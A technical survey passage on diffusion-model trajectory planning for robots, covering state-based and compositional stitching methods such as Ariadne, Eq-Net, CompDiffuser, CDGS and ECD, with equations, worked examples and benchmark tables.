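Stitching relies on recorded movements, while an older method, introduced by Wang, Oba and colleagues (2023) in *Cold Diffusion on the Replay Buffer*, uses recorded states to keep plans out of walls. They were motivated by the observation that ordinary noise can put any intermediate state inside an obstacle, and that denoising doesn't always get it out.

Moving each state in a finished plan to the nearest recorded state does not fix a plan that runs through a wall. In the two-corridor example, a plan with positions (−1, −0.4, 0.3, 1) would become (−1, −1, 1, 1), which still jumps from one corridor to the other. The robot would drive up to the wall between them and get stuck.

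Wang and colleagues changed the noise instead. At noise step $k$ out of $K$, they replace each state in a trajectory with a random recorded state within a distance of

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{k}{K}\,d_{\max}$$

where $d_{\max}$ depends on the size of the environment. At the highest noise level, the trajectory is a random collection of recorded states. A network learns to restore the original from it. To plan, the method picks recorded states at random, pins the start and goal, and has the network estimate the clean trajectory. It then replaces the estimated states with recorded ones from a smaller radius, pins the ends again and repeats.

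| Task | Diffuser | Cold diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Maze with narrow passages | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Pick and place, with a wall | 46.7% | 70.9% |
| Push, with a wall | 58.6% | 71.0% |
| Pick and place, no wall | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Push, no wall | 70.6% | 89.9% |

In picking and placing, nearly all the gain came when there was a wall, which fits the explanation. In pushing, though, cold diffusion gained 12 points with the wall and 19 without it, so something other than avoiding walls must have helped, perhaps the smoother plans that Wang and colleagues noticed.

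This method still needs trajectories, because the network learns from whole demonstrations how to order the states. It also does badly in places the robot seldom visited, where there are few recorded states to choose from.

### Planning without any trajectories

Yong and colleagues propose Ariadne, a planner that goes further and learns from states alone, so its training data need not come from a moving robot. For a six-jointed arm above a table, they sampled arm positions at random and kept the ones that hit nothing. A generative model learned the distribution of these valid states, and Ariadne uses the shape of that distribution to build a path from a start $x_0$ to a goal $x_1$.

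It begins with a small move straight towards the goal:

$$x' = x + (x_1 - x_0)\,\Delta t$$

This may take the state off the data manifold. A normal direction is one that points directly away from the manifold, and a tangent direction runs along it. Ariadne removes the normal part of the move:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x' - \sum_{n}\langle x' - x,\, n\rangle\, n$$

where the sum runs over perpendicular unit vectors $n$ that together span all the normal directions.

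For example, the manifold might be a quarter circle of radius 1 from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With $\Delta t = 0.1$, the first move leads to (0.9, 0.1). The normal direction at the start is (1, 0), so removing the normal part of the move gives (1.0, 0.1), almost exactly on the circle. But every removal shortens the step, so with very small steps, time would run out with the path at an angle of about 74°, 16° short of the goal.

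To correct for this, Yong and colleagues write the path as a straight line plus a detour $\varphi$:

$$x(t) = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\varphi(t)$$

The factor $2t(1-t)$ is zero at both ends, so the path must start at $x_0$ and finish at $x_1$ for any bounded detour. Differentiating gives the speed at each moment:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \underbrace{(x_1 - x_0)}_{\text{move}} + \underbrace{(2-4t)\,\varphi}_{\text{correction}} + \underbrace{2t(1-t)\,\frac{d\varphi}{dt}}_{\text{projection}}$$

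Ariadne sets the last term equal to the removal of the normal part, so $\varphi$ is the running total of the removed parts, each divided by $2t(1-t)$. The correction pushes the path further from the straight line until halfway, then changes sign and brings the path back towards the goal.

The correction can also push the path off the manifold, so the two aims conflict in practice. Yong and colleagues measured this on a semicircle:

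| Method | Average distance from the semicircle | Distance from the goal at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 0.880 | 0 |
| Move and project | 0.032 | 3.365 |
| Move, project and correct | 0.080 | 0.400 |

With the correction, the path ends more than eight times closer to the goal but is on average 2.5 times as far from the semicircle. It still doesn't quite reach the goal, because the steps have a finite size and the normal directions are estimates.

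### Finding the normal directions

The score points towards denser data, so near the manifold it is roughly a normal direction. But the score is a single vector, and a manifold can have several independent normal directions, as a curve in three-dimensional space has two at every point. Ariadne therefore uses the Jacobian of the score, the matrix describing how the score changes as the state moves slightly in each direction.

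Suppose the data form a thin band in a plane, with a standard deviation of 1 along the band and 0.1 across it. For a Gaussian, the score and its Jacobian are

$$\nabla\log p = (-x,\,-100\,y), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -100 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $J$ are −1 along the band and −100 across it. A strongly negative eigenvalue means the density falls quickly in that direction, so it is normal to the band. Ariadne picks the directions with eigenvalues below a threshold.

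The Jacobian of an exact score is the matrix of second derivatives of the log density, so it is symmetric and has perpendicular eigenvectors. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) notes that the Jacobian of a learned score is not exactly symmetric. Ariadne restores the symmetry by averaging the Jacobian with its transpose, $(J + J^\top)/2$. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) uses an alternative that avoids derivatives. It collects scores at many slightly noisy copies of one point and counts the independent directions they span, which gives the number of normal directions.

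An open maze fits the idea of a manifold only loosely. A corridor has width, so a robot in the middle can move in every direction, and no direction is strictly normal to the manifold. But the density falls towards the walls, and the model's smoothing spreads that fall into the corridor. This probably explains why Yong and colleagues used a threshold of −0.0001 for the maze, which accepts almost any negative eigenvalue, and −20 for two robot arms. A new task is likely to need its own threshold.

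### Ariadne's results

On Maze2D, Ariadne scored 55.7 in the medium maze and 50.6 in the large one, which was 3.0 and 8.7 points higher than the Diffuser trained without routes to the goal. Yong and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for these scores, and the 3-point lead could easily be noise. Diffuser trained on all the trajectories scored more than twice as high as Ariadne. Knowing the valid states therefore helped about as much as having trajectories that didn't lead to the goal, and much less than having ones that did.

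The straight line to the goal is probably the weak point. In a maze, the correct route often first leads away from the goal, so a planner that moves towards the goal and slides along walls can enter a dead end that points towards it. The set of valid states includes both the dead end and the correct corridor, but does not indicate which to enter. Yong and colleagues acknowledge that a simple reference path can fail to reflect the overall layout on long routes, and suggest better reference paths as future work.

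Ariadne did better at arm movements, where a modest detour is often enough. With the six-jointed arm, it avoided collisions in 60.8% of problems, compared with 12.3% for a straight line. The comparison included no other method, so it shows that the geometry helps but not how Ariadne ranks against other methods.

The test with two seven-jointed arms used stronger baselines, RRT and PBDMP. RRT is a classical method that grows a tree of collision-free movements from the start until a branch reaches the goal. PBDMP is a diffusion planner that learns from trajectories and takes obstacle positions as input.

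| Scene | RRT | PBDMP | Ariadne |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven small obstacles | 47.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Five small obstacles | 36.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Five larger obstacles | 50.5% | 54.0% | 52.0% |

Ariadne and PBDMP perform about equally well. When Yong and colleagues retrained Ariadne's model five times, its success rate varied with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, as large as the gaps in the table. Matching PBDMP without any trajectories is still a good result. However, PBDMP can work in several scenes, while Ariadne needs a new set of states and a new model for each one, and training takes 2 to 12 hours.

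Ariadne also planned faster than RRT, taking 1.1 to 2.0 seconds per problem against 7.9 to 25.8, and made no collision checks while planning. Yong and colleagues had already run those checks when they filtered the training states. Classical search could probably do better than RRT did in these tests. RRT scored only 10.7 on the large Maze2D maze, although a search with a collision checker should find a route through a two-dimensional maze given enough time. Its search budget or the controller that followed its paths may have lowered its score.

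The main limit of planning from states is that two neighbouring valid states need not have a valid movement between them. A parked car and the same car half a metre to its left are both valid states, but a car can't slide sideways. Similarly, tipping a full glass can empty it, but tipping an empty glass can't fill it. Yong and colleagues say that Ariadne doesn't handle dynamics that are irreversible, discontinuous or strongly dependent on the action. They propose learning from pairs of consecutive states instead, but the training data would then have to cover transitions again.

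### Measuring coverage before training

Counting what the recordings cover can show which of these methods might work. For a maze, one can divide the map into cells and count the cells the recordings visit and the moves they contain between neighbouring cells, in each direction. A graph search over those moves finds the start-goal pairs that some chain of recorded moves connects, and one can then count how many of these pairs a single recording connects. Stitching can help with the rest of these pairs. Pairs that no chain connects need new recordings.

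The percentage of moves covered can be misleading by itself. Suppose the recordings of the 50-cell corridor contain every move except the two through its central passage. They cover 98% of the moves but connect only 1,200 of the 2,450 pairs of start and goal cells, or 49%. If only one direction through the passage is missing, 625 pairs are still unconnected. SCoTS's distance is symmetric, so it can't represent the difference between the two directions.

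This kind of counting is harder when the state contains many numbers. Ten bins for each of 14 joint angles would give $10^{14}$ bins, almost all of them empty. Counting only a few quantities that matter for the task is more practical. For a robot that avoids moving obstacles, *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2025) divides the obstacle's distance, angle, speed and heading into bins and reports the share of bins that contain at least one example. Coverage was close to 100% for combinations of up to three quantities but only 62% for all four together, so checking each quantity separately would have missed the gaps. For an arm that picks up objects, the object's position and height would be sensible quantities to count first. The demonstrations for DROM varied little in height, which a simple count could have revealed before any model was trained.

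## Building long plans from short ones

SCoTS joins short recordings before training. A planner can also join short segments while it generates a plan, so the recordings need only contain the local movements, not long routes. The network can do this if each time step depends only on its neighbours, or the sampler can do it by denoising several short plans together and constraining them to connect.

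### Why a narrow view helps a network recombine recordings

The ideal denoiser compares a noisy plan with whole recordings, which is why it always ends on a copy of one of them. Now suppose that it estimates each state from a window of $r$ time steps on either side, with no information about where in the plan the window lies. Its best estimate for step $j$ is a weighted average over the middle states of all windows in all recordings:

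$$D_j(\tau^i) = \sum_{n,m} w_{n,m}\, s_{n,m}, \qquad w_{n,m} \propto \exp\left(-\|\tau^i_{j-r:j+r} - a\,\tau_{(n),\,m-r:m+r}\|^2 / 2v\right)$$

Here $s_{n,m}$ is the state at step $m$ of recording $n$, and $a$ and $v$ are the scale and noise variance defined earlier. Each window has its own weights, so a plan can start by following one recording and end by following another.

Clark and Shkurti (2025), in *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?*, name the two properties involved. A network has a local receptive field if its output at one time step depends only on nearby steps. It is shift equivariant if shifting the whole noisy trajectory in time shifts the output by the same amount and changes nothing else.

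If one training recording runs from A to B in 80 steps and another runs from B to C, a plan from A to C needs the second recording's opening movements at step 80. Those movements appeared only at step 1 in training, so this input is new to a network that uses absolute positions in the sequence. A shift-equivariant network treats the movements the same way at either step, so the input is familiar as long as the network doesn't also use distant steps, which come from a different recording.

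Windows that span the join between two recordings must also resemble recorded windows. For all of them to match exactly, the two recordings must share at least $2r$ consecutive states. Smaller windows therefore make joining easier, though near matches are often good enough in practice.

The start and goal can still influence the middle of the plan when the denoiser's view is narrow. Each denoising step carries information up to $r$ time steps further, so with $r = 3$ and 100 denoising steps it can travel 300 time steps. However, it may arrive late, when the noise is low and the route through the middle is already set.

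### Comparing three networks

Clark and Shkurti compared three denoisers. The U-Net, which Diffuser uses, is a convolutional network that repeatedly shortens the sequence and then restores its length. They found that its output at each step depends on the whole plan and that the shortening breaks shift equivariance. DiT is a transformer whose output at each step also depends on the whole plan, and it receives each step's position as an input. Their own network, Eq-Net, is a stack of small convolutions that never shortens the sequence, so by design it is shift equivariant and its output at each step depends only on nearby steps.

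The tasks were designed to have many more valid outcomes than recordings. In a maze with about 705,000 shortest routes from corner to corner, the training data contained 316 of them. In another task, a simulated robot arm moved three blocks between two plates, and the training data contained 50 of the 7,056 possible outcomes. A generated trajectory counted as memorised if everything it did had appeared together in one recording. Eq-Net produced a larger share of novel trajectories than the other two networks in all five tasks where this was measured.

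New routes are useful only if they go where the user wants. In a smaller maze, Clark and Shkurti recorded about 200 random walks between points on the edge. They then fixed the start and goal of each plan to a pair of points that no single recording connected.

| Network | Local | Ignores position | Runs completed | Different successful routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-Net | No | No | 0% | 0 |
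| U-Net trained on shifted recordings | No | Roughly | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Eq-Net with position added | Yes | No | 13.4% | 11 |
| Eq-Net | Yes | Yes | 83.8% | 117 |

In the second row, Clark and Shkurti shifted each recording left by a random number of steps and filled the gap at the end with its last state. Training on these recordings makes the network less sensitive to position, but only approximately shift equivariant. They conclude that locality matters more than shift equivariance. The order of the middle rows supports this, although the comparison isn't quite fair, because one row has exact locality and the other only rough equivariance. The bottom two rows show that position also matters a great deal, since giving Eq-Net the position of each step lowered its score by 70 percentage points.

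On a real arm with only three recordings, Eq-Net completed a new combination of picking and placing in 77% of attempts, while the U-Net and DiT never did.

These tasks suit a local network because their pieces combine almost freely. In the large maze, any sequence of moves right and down is valid. Stacking six cubes is more constrained because each cube can be used only once, and little prevents a network with access only to nearby steps from planning to pick up the same cube twice. Clark and Shkurti counted such incomplete trajectories separately, and they say they only considered tasks designed to require stitching.

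### More recordings also make a network local

All three networks learned to recombine routes in the large maze once they had enough recordings. Eq-Net began to do this with around 56 recordings, DiT with around 560 and the U-Net with around 5,600, so Eq-Net needed about a hundredth of the U-Net's data. Even 10,000 recordings cover less than 1.5% of the possible routes, so the U-Net can't have succeeded by memorising most of them.

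To see what had changed, Clark and Shkurti measured how strongly one denoised state depended on every state in the noisy plan. They summed the width of the window containing half of this influence over the denoising process. The window shrank as they added data, mostly in the later denoising steps.

This is because distant steps become less informative as the dataset grows, so the network learns to rely on them less. At each junction in the recordings, the robot picked right or down at random. With 10 recordings, three or four of these choices usually identify the recording and so predict the rest of the route, whereas with 10,000 it takes about 13.

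Replanning achieves something similar with any network. A diffusion policy that generates 16 actions at a time can't depend on what happens 200 steps later, and it trains on short pieces from every part of a recording. Clark and Shkurti found that such a policy recombined skills about as well as Eq-Net on two simulated arm tasks. This is consistent with the cup-grasping policy of He and colleagues, which replayed its recordings, because a policy can replay a short piece of one recording, take a new observation, and continue with a piece of another.

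### A cross of arm movements

In *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models*, O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis (2025) tested related ideas on a Franka arm, using flow matching instead of diffusion. The recorded movements formed a cross, each running straight from one end to the opposite end. At test time, the arm had to turn at the centre to connect ends that no recording connected.

One test fixed the ends of the plan at the true start and goal, then measured how far the neighbouring planned states were from them. A large distance means the plan jumps at its ends.

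| Network | Start and goal as a separate input | Start and goal pinned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U-Net | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Transformer | 1.73 | 0.30 |

Pinning the start and goal reduced the error by a factor of four to six, and switching from the transformer to the U-Net reduced it by a factor of about two. When the start and goal are given as a separate input, they reach every time step at once, so each state can depend on the exact pair. With pinning, this information has to spread through the plan.

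O'Mahoney and colleagues call the U-Net local, but Clark and Shkurti measured a global receptive field. The measurement is more convincing, because a U-Net that halves a 64-step plan three times leaves only eight positions, and a kernel five positions wide then spans 40 of the original steps. The U-Net is probably less global than a transformer, which would be enough to explain the results in the table.

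The network wasn't enough by itself. The error of 0.16 came from recordings made with independent random noise on each joint's torque. Without this noise, the error was 0.81, and with the same noise on every joint it was 1.62. O'Mahoney and colleagues suspect that independent noise breaks up fixed patterns among the joints, which would otherwise tie each movement to its own recording. The error doesn't measure the middle of the plan, so a plan could score well and still include an impossible turn.

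### When a local rule works for longer plans

Whether a convolutional network trained on short plans also produces good longer ones depends on more than its architecture, as Xi (2026), in *When Do Local Score Models Extrapolate Across Size?*, shows. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and $y$ is the noisy data, the score at position $i$ responds to a change at another position $j$ by

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{score}_i}{\partial y_j} = \frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j \mid y)$$

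The covariance measures how much the clean values at the two positions still depend on each other once we know the noisy data. A local network can represent the correct score only if this dependence has died away by the edge of its receptive field.

Xi tested the idea on two-dimensional grids of numbers with known scores, not on planners. When the dependence was short-ranged, a network trained on grids 16 positions wide had almost the same error on much larger ones. When the dependence was long-ranged, the relative error rose from 0.40 at width 16 to 0.81 at width 64. In an intermediate case, enlarging the network's radius from 4 to 14 positions cut the error from 0.27 to 0.14.

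The formula shows why choosing a route is difficult for a local network. In the two-corridor example, each recording stays at −1 or at 1 throughout. If $\hat{x}$ is the current estimate of the position, the covariance between any two time steps is $1 - \hat{x}^2$, however far apart they are. Early in denoising, $\hat{x}$ is close to 0, so the covariance is close to 1 across the whole plan. All the time steps share one choice of corridor, and no local network can represent that choice correctly at this stage.

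Some of these long-range links only reflect which routes were recorded, so a planner should ignore them when stitching. A narrow receptive field removes them, but it also removes essential links, such as staying on the same side of a wall.

### Chunks that depend on their neighbours

The sampler can also do the joining. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* describes how Compositional Diffuser, or CompDiffuser, divides a long plan into $K$ overlapping chunks, each no longer than the trajectories it trained on. It models the whole plan, from start $q_s$ to goal $q_g$, as

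$$p(\tau \mid q_s, q_g) \propto p(\tau_1 \mid q_s, \tau_2)\; p(\tau_K \mid \tau_{K-1}, q_g) \prod_{k=2}^{K-1} p(\tau_k \mid \tau_{k-1}, \tau_{k+1})$$

Only the first chunk receives the start and only the last receives the goal. The chunks between them depend on their neighbours alone.

The same network denoises every chunk of the plan. During training, it receives a noisy piece of a recording and, as context, separately noised copies of the piece's first and last stretches, which stand in for the overlaps with neighbouring chunks. In some training examples, the real start or goal state replaces one of the copies. At planning time, all chunks begin as random noise. At each noise level, the sampler denoises every chunk using its neighbours' current overlaps as context, so each chunk influences the ones beside it as it forms.

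The sampler can update all chunks in parallel or one after another, so that each chunk receives the newly denoised version of the chunk before it. For a four-legged robot in OGBench's giant maze, sequential updates raised success from 18% to 27% without replanning and from 48% to 65% with it. But generating a nine-chunk plan took 5.0 seconds sequentially and 2.7 seconds in parallel, compared with 0.23 seconds for Decision Diffuser, which produces a plan of the same length in one piece.

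Finally, CompDiffuser blends the overlaps into one trajectory. It generates several candidates and keeps the one whose overlapping chunks agree best.

Test routes in OGBench's "Stitch" tasks can span 30 maze blocks. Generative Skill Chaining, an earlier method that averages the scores of neighbouring chunks where they overlap, reached the goal in 29% of giant-maze runs with a point robot, 20% with a four-legged robot and 5% with a humanoid. CompDiffuser reached it in 68%, 65% and 67% of runs, respectively.

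Above a minimum, the number of chunks had little effect on CompDiffuser's success rate. With 7 to 12 chunks, its success rate for the point robot stayed between 50% and 56% without replanning, while the older method's fell from 21% to zero. When CompDiffuser had more chunks than it needed, the planned path went back and forth to use up the extra length.

### A nine-chunk plan through a wall

Those scores come from planning only the robot's position on the map. When CompDiffuser also planned the four-legged robot's joint positions, success in the giant maze fell from 65% to 41%. Adding joint velocities lowered it to 28%.

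The paper's failure analysis includes one of these 29-dimensional plans, made from nine chunks. It begins at the start and ends at the goal, and most of it is valid, but the second chunk goes straight through walls. The neighbouring chunks moved only two or three blocks each, which left a gap longer than any recorded trajectory. The second chunk could bridge that gap only with a movement unlike anything in the training data.

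Such a plan has little slack. On a 30-block route, nine chunks have to average at least 3.3 blocks each, or more counting overlaps, and no recording covers more than four. If a few chunks fall short, the others can't make up the difference with familiar movements. With clearly too few chunks, the plan has gaps. In one task that required about eight, plans with three to six chunks connected correctly to the start and goal but not in between.

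CompDiffuser can also fail when its plan is good. In one documented case, the plan was free of collisions, but the inverse dynamics model couldn't get the robot around a right turn, and the robot got stuck.

Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, generated 20 position-only plans for each of the five giant-maze tasks with the four-legged robot and counted those that crossed no wall. For CompDiffuser, this share ranged from 15% to 60% across the tasks, so invalid plans are common even without the extra dimensions.

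### Two valid routes and an invalid average

Neighbouring chunks can follow different routes, which is part of the problem. In the earlier example, there is an obstacle at 0, with routes past it at 1 and −1. If two chunks share the state beside the obstacle, the first may take the route at 1 and the second the route at −1. Each chunk would be valid with a suitable neighbour, but averaging their estimates puts the shared state at 0, inside the obstacle.

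Researchers call this mode averaging, where a mode is a peak in the distribution of plans. The two scores point in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so they barely push the state out of the obstacle. Blending finished chunks has a similar effect. With CompDiffuser's blending weights, the state halfway through the overlap would be 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × (−1) = −0.46, and the path would cross from one side to the other within the overlap.

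The risk grows with the number of chunks. If nine chunks each chose a side independently, all nine would agree only once in 256 attempts. Conditioning on neighbours makes agreement much more likely. However, Lee and colleagues and *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (Sun, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) both found that CompDiffuser still jumped between routes in toy problems like this one, and more often as the plans grew longer.

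### Searching while denoising

*Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (Mishra, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CDGS, a method that keeps many candidate plans and discards the bad ones during sampling. CDGS adds two steps to the older score averaging.

The first is resampling, in which CDGS denoises a plan by one step, adds the noise back and denoises again, several times at each noise level. Each round passes information one chunk further, so distant chunks can become consistent with each other before the noise level drops.

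In the second step, CDGS prunes the set of plans. It takes the current estimate of each clean plan, noises its chunks deterministically, and records how much the network's noise estimate changes between noise levels. The noise estimate tends to change smoothly for chunks similar to the training data, but changes abruptly for chunks that fall between modes. CDGS keeps the plans with the smoothest changes and copies them to refill the set.

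CDGS raised success in the giant maze to 87% for the point robot and 85% for the four-legged one. Resampling without pruning already achieved 78% and 82%. For the humanoid, CDGS reached only 55%, compared with the 64% that Mishra and colleagues list for CompDiffuser.

Pruning mattered much more for robot-arm tasks, where the planner had to choose a sequence of skills as well as the movements. The table shows success over 50 attempts. In the second column, the averaging method was given the correct order of skills in advance.

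| Task (number of skills) | Averaging, order given | Averaging | Resampling only | Resampling and pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch a cube with a hook (4) | 78% | 18% | 24% | 64% |
| Fetch it and place it on a rack (5) | 80% | 4% | 12% | 58% |
| Push a cube under a rack (4) | 88% | 0% | 12% | 84% |
| Fetch it first, then push it (7) | 64% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Put one cube in another's place (4) | 82% | 7% | 11% | 42% |
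| Fetch it first, then replace the other (7) | 48% | 0% | 0% | 18% |

CDGS did about as well as the planner that knows the correct order on the shorter pushing task, but succeeded about half as often or less on the last two. The claim in the paper's summary that CDGS matches that planner therefore doesn't hold for those two tasks. Still, averaging without the order almost never solved the longer tasks, so the search clearly found useful sequences.

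CDGS requires extra computation. For the seven-skill tasks, it kept 100 candidates, and its resampling schedule totals about 275 denoising rounds, whereas ordinary sampling would need 10.

### Making the corrections consistent

Sun and colleagues trace the disagreement to a missing term in the update. CompDiffuser predicts the inside of a chunk from its boundary, but the boundary doesn't respond when the inside disagrees with that prediction. Their method, ECD, adds up the disagreement in all chunks as a single energy:

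$$E(\tau) = \sum_k \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|x_k - \mu_k(b_k)\|^2$$

Here $x_k$ is the current noisy chunk, $b_k$ is its boundary states, and $\mu_k(b_k)$ is the network's prediction from those states. I leave out the weights that stop overlapping states from counting twice.

A reduced example has one boundary state $b$ and one interior state $x$, with $\sigma = 1$ and a network that predicts the interior to be on the same side as the boundary, $\mu(b) = b$. The interior starts at $x = 0.9$, close to the route at 1, and the boundary starts at $b = -0.1$, not yet close to any route. Ordinary stitching pulls $x$ towards −0.1, back into the obstacle, and leaves $b$ unchanged. Gradient descent on the energy also moves $b$ towards $x$. With a step size of 0.3, $x$ moves to 0.6 and $b$ moves to 0.2, so the boundary is now on the same side as the interior.

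The example also shows why ordinary stitching isn't consistent. Its correction for the pair $(x, b)$ is $(b - x,\ 0)$. The derivative of the first entry with respect to $b$ is 1, but the derivative of the second with respect to $x$ is 0. These cross-derivatives would have to be equal if the correction were a gradient, so it can't be the score of any probability distribution over whole plans. The energy gives $(b - x,\ x - b)$, whose cross-derivatives are both 1.

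Computing the extra term exactly requires differentiating through the network at every step. Sun and colleagues approximate it by assuming that each state depends mainly on the states just before and after it. For the point robot in the giant maze, the exact version succeeded in 86% of runs and took 17 seconds per episode, while the approximation succeeded in 84% and took 8 seconds.

ECD adds the energy's gradient to CompDiffuser's usual update, so the mathematical guarantee covers only this correction, not the whole sampler. A consistent energy can also have low points at invalid plans. When ECD planned the four-legged robot's joint positions as well as its location, it succeeded in 51% of giant-maze trials, compared with 41% for CompDiffuser. This was still far below the success rate for planning location alone.

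### Refining plans with the network's own errors

RCD, a refinement method from Lee and colleagues, pushes each denoising step towards plans that the network can reconstruct. It adds noise to the current estimate of the clean plan, denoises it once and measures how far the result is from the original estimate.

The obstacle example shows why this error is informative. With $a = 0.8$ and $v = 0.36$, the ideal denoiser for two routes at 1 and −1 returns $\tanh(a\,y/v)$ for a noisy value $y$. If the added noise is 0.3, a state at 1 becomes 1.1 and the denoiser returns 0.985, a squared error of about 0.0002. A state at 0, inside the obstacle, becomes 0.3 and the denoiser returns 0.58, a squared error of 0.34, which is about 1,500 times as large.

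Two chunks can each reconstruct well and still disagree, so RCD adds a penalty for differences in their overlaps:

$$\mathcal{E} = \|\hat\tau - \hat\tau_{\text{rec}}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\|\hat\tau_k - \hat\tau_{k+1}\|^2_{\text{overlap}}$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is the estimated clean plan, $\hat\tau_{\text{rec}}$ is its reconstruction, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, which compares the reconstructed chunks. RCD uses the gradient of this total to reduce it, with the existing network and no further training.

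Lee and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of reconstruction errors over all noise levels bounds how improbable a plan is. RCD uses only one noise level at a time, and a small error at one level doesn't guarantee a small sum. A small error is therefore useful evidence that a plan is probable, but it doesn't prove it.

Each denoising step now needs an extra pass through the network and a gradient. This still takes less compute than maintaining many candidates. Lee and colleagues report that RCD runs about ten times faster than search-based methods and consistently succeeds more often than earlier composition methods. Its gains were largest on the longest tasks.

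### Coupling the initial noise

*Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* makes the initial noise of the chunks dependent before denoising begins. Each chunk's noise, taken alone, must keep its usual distribution, or the network would receive unfamiliar inputs.

A simple construction illustrates how this can work. Let chunk $k$ start from

$$z_k = \sqrt{\rho}\,c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_k$$

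where all chunks share the random number $c$, each has its own $e_k$, and both are standard normal. Every $z_k$ is then standard normal too, and any two have correlation $\rho$. In the obstacle example, a deterministic sampler with the ideal denoiser sends positive noise to the route at 1 and negative noise to the route at −1. Two chunks choose the same side with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

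This is 50% for independent noise and 86% for $\rho = 0.9$.

Drawing correlated noise takes almost no extra computation. But it helps only if similar noise leads to compatible routes, which is less clear when one chunk has to turn left and the next right. Samplers that add fresh noise at every step would also weaken the effect, unless that noise is correlated too.

### Success rates and running times

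Sun and colleagues ran several methods in the giant mazes under one protocol and on the same graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 5090. The times are for planning during one episode.

| Method | Point robot | Time | Four-legged robot | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score averaging | 39% | 5 s | 36% | 20 s |
| CompDiffuser | 77% | 8 s | 72% | 17 s |
| CDGS, 4 resampling rounds | 69% | 14 s | 78% | 46 s |
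| CDGS, 8 resampling rounds | 68% | 29 s | 82% | 168 s |
| ECD | 84% | 8 s | 82% | 25 s |

ECD has the best balance of success and speed here. Its lead over CompDiffuser for the four-legged robot is less certain than it looks, because success varied by 6 to 9 points across only three runs of each method. CDGS's success with the point robot was 18 points lower here than in tests by Mishra and colleagues, and doubling its resampling rounds didn't help. Someone choosing between these methods should rerun them on their own task.

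None of these methods is clearly better than preparing the data in advance. Hierarchical Diffuser, trained on trajectories from SCoTS, scored higher in the same mazes than every method in the table, though under a different protocol. An advantage of composing plans during sampling is that it doesn't need a stitched dataset.

### When the short pieces are unfamiliar

All of these methods assume that the local model is right. Mishra and colleagues point out that even with an ideal model, CDGS can't complete a plan unless each skill can start from a state in which the previous one ends. If every recorded placing motion ends with the cup on a table and every pouring motion starts with the cup on a shelf, resampling can't connect them.

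A changed scene is more dangerous, because the plan may look perfect. Suppose someone closes a doorway that many recorded trajectories pass through, and the planner doesn't receive the map. Each chunk through the doorway is still a familiar movement that reconstructs well, agrees with neighbouring chunks where they overlap and has low energy. CDGS would therefore keep the plan, and RCD would not move it away from the doorway. If a detour exists but few recorded trajectories follow it, ranking plans by familiarity may even favour the closed doorway.

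Unfamiliar postures cause the opposite problem. If the robot starts in a posture that no recording contains, a valid first chunk can have a large reconstruction error because the network wasn't trained on similar examples. Adjusting the plan to reduce this error then pulls it towards recorded movements that start from a different posture.

More candidates or better coordination can help with a gap like the one in the nine-chunk plan if the route can be divided differently so that every chunk stays within four blocks. Otherwise, the planner needs new recordings or another source of information, such as a map, a collision checker or a model of the robot's dynamics.

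## Projecting samples back onto the data manifold

A planner can also use its training recordings while it generates a plan. If a partly denoised plan has drifted away from the recordings most like it, the planner can remove the part that those recordings don't support. Lee and Choi's LoMAP (Local Manifold Approximation and Projection) does this without further training. They designed it to correct errors from reward guidance, which shifts each denoising step towards a higher return.

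### What exact guidance requires

Reward guidance aims to sample from the reweighted distribution $\tilde p(\tau^0) \propto p(\tau^0)\,e^{J(\tau^0)}$, where $J$ is the return. The sampler works with noisy trajectories, so it needs the noisy version of this distribution. Adding noise and applying Bayes' rule gives

$$\tilde p(\tau^i) \propto \int q(\tau^i \mid \tau^0)\,p(\tau^0)\,e^{J(\tau^0)}\,d\tau^0 = p(\tau^i)\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{J(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^i\right]$$

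The expectation runs over all the clean trajectories that could lie behind $\tau^i$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient splits the score into two parts:

$$\nabla\log\tilde p(\tau^i) = \nabla\log p(\tau^i) + \nabla\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{J(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^i\right]$$

A guided diffusion planner samples using the sum of two terms: the score of the data distribution, which the denoiser estimates, and a guidance gradient. If both were exact, the plan would stay on the data manifold, because guidance reweights the data distribution and gives no probability to a trajectory that had none before.

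Diffuser's return network learns something else. It minimises the squared error between its prediction and the return, so the best it can do is output the average return, $\mathbb{E}[J(\tau^0) \mid \tau^i]$. The exponential function curves upwards, so Jensen's inequality gives $e^{\mathbb{E}[J]} \le \mathbb{E}[e^J]$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\tau^0) \mid \tau^i] \;\le\; \log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{J(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^i\right]$$

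Suppose a noisy plan is equally likely to turn into route A, with a return of 0, or route B, with a return of 5. The average return is 2.5, while the exact quantity is $\log((1 + e^5)/2) \approx 4.3$.

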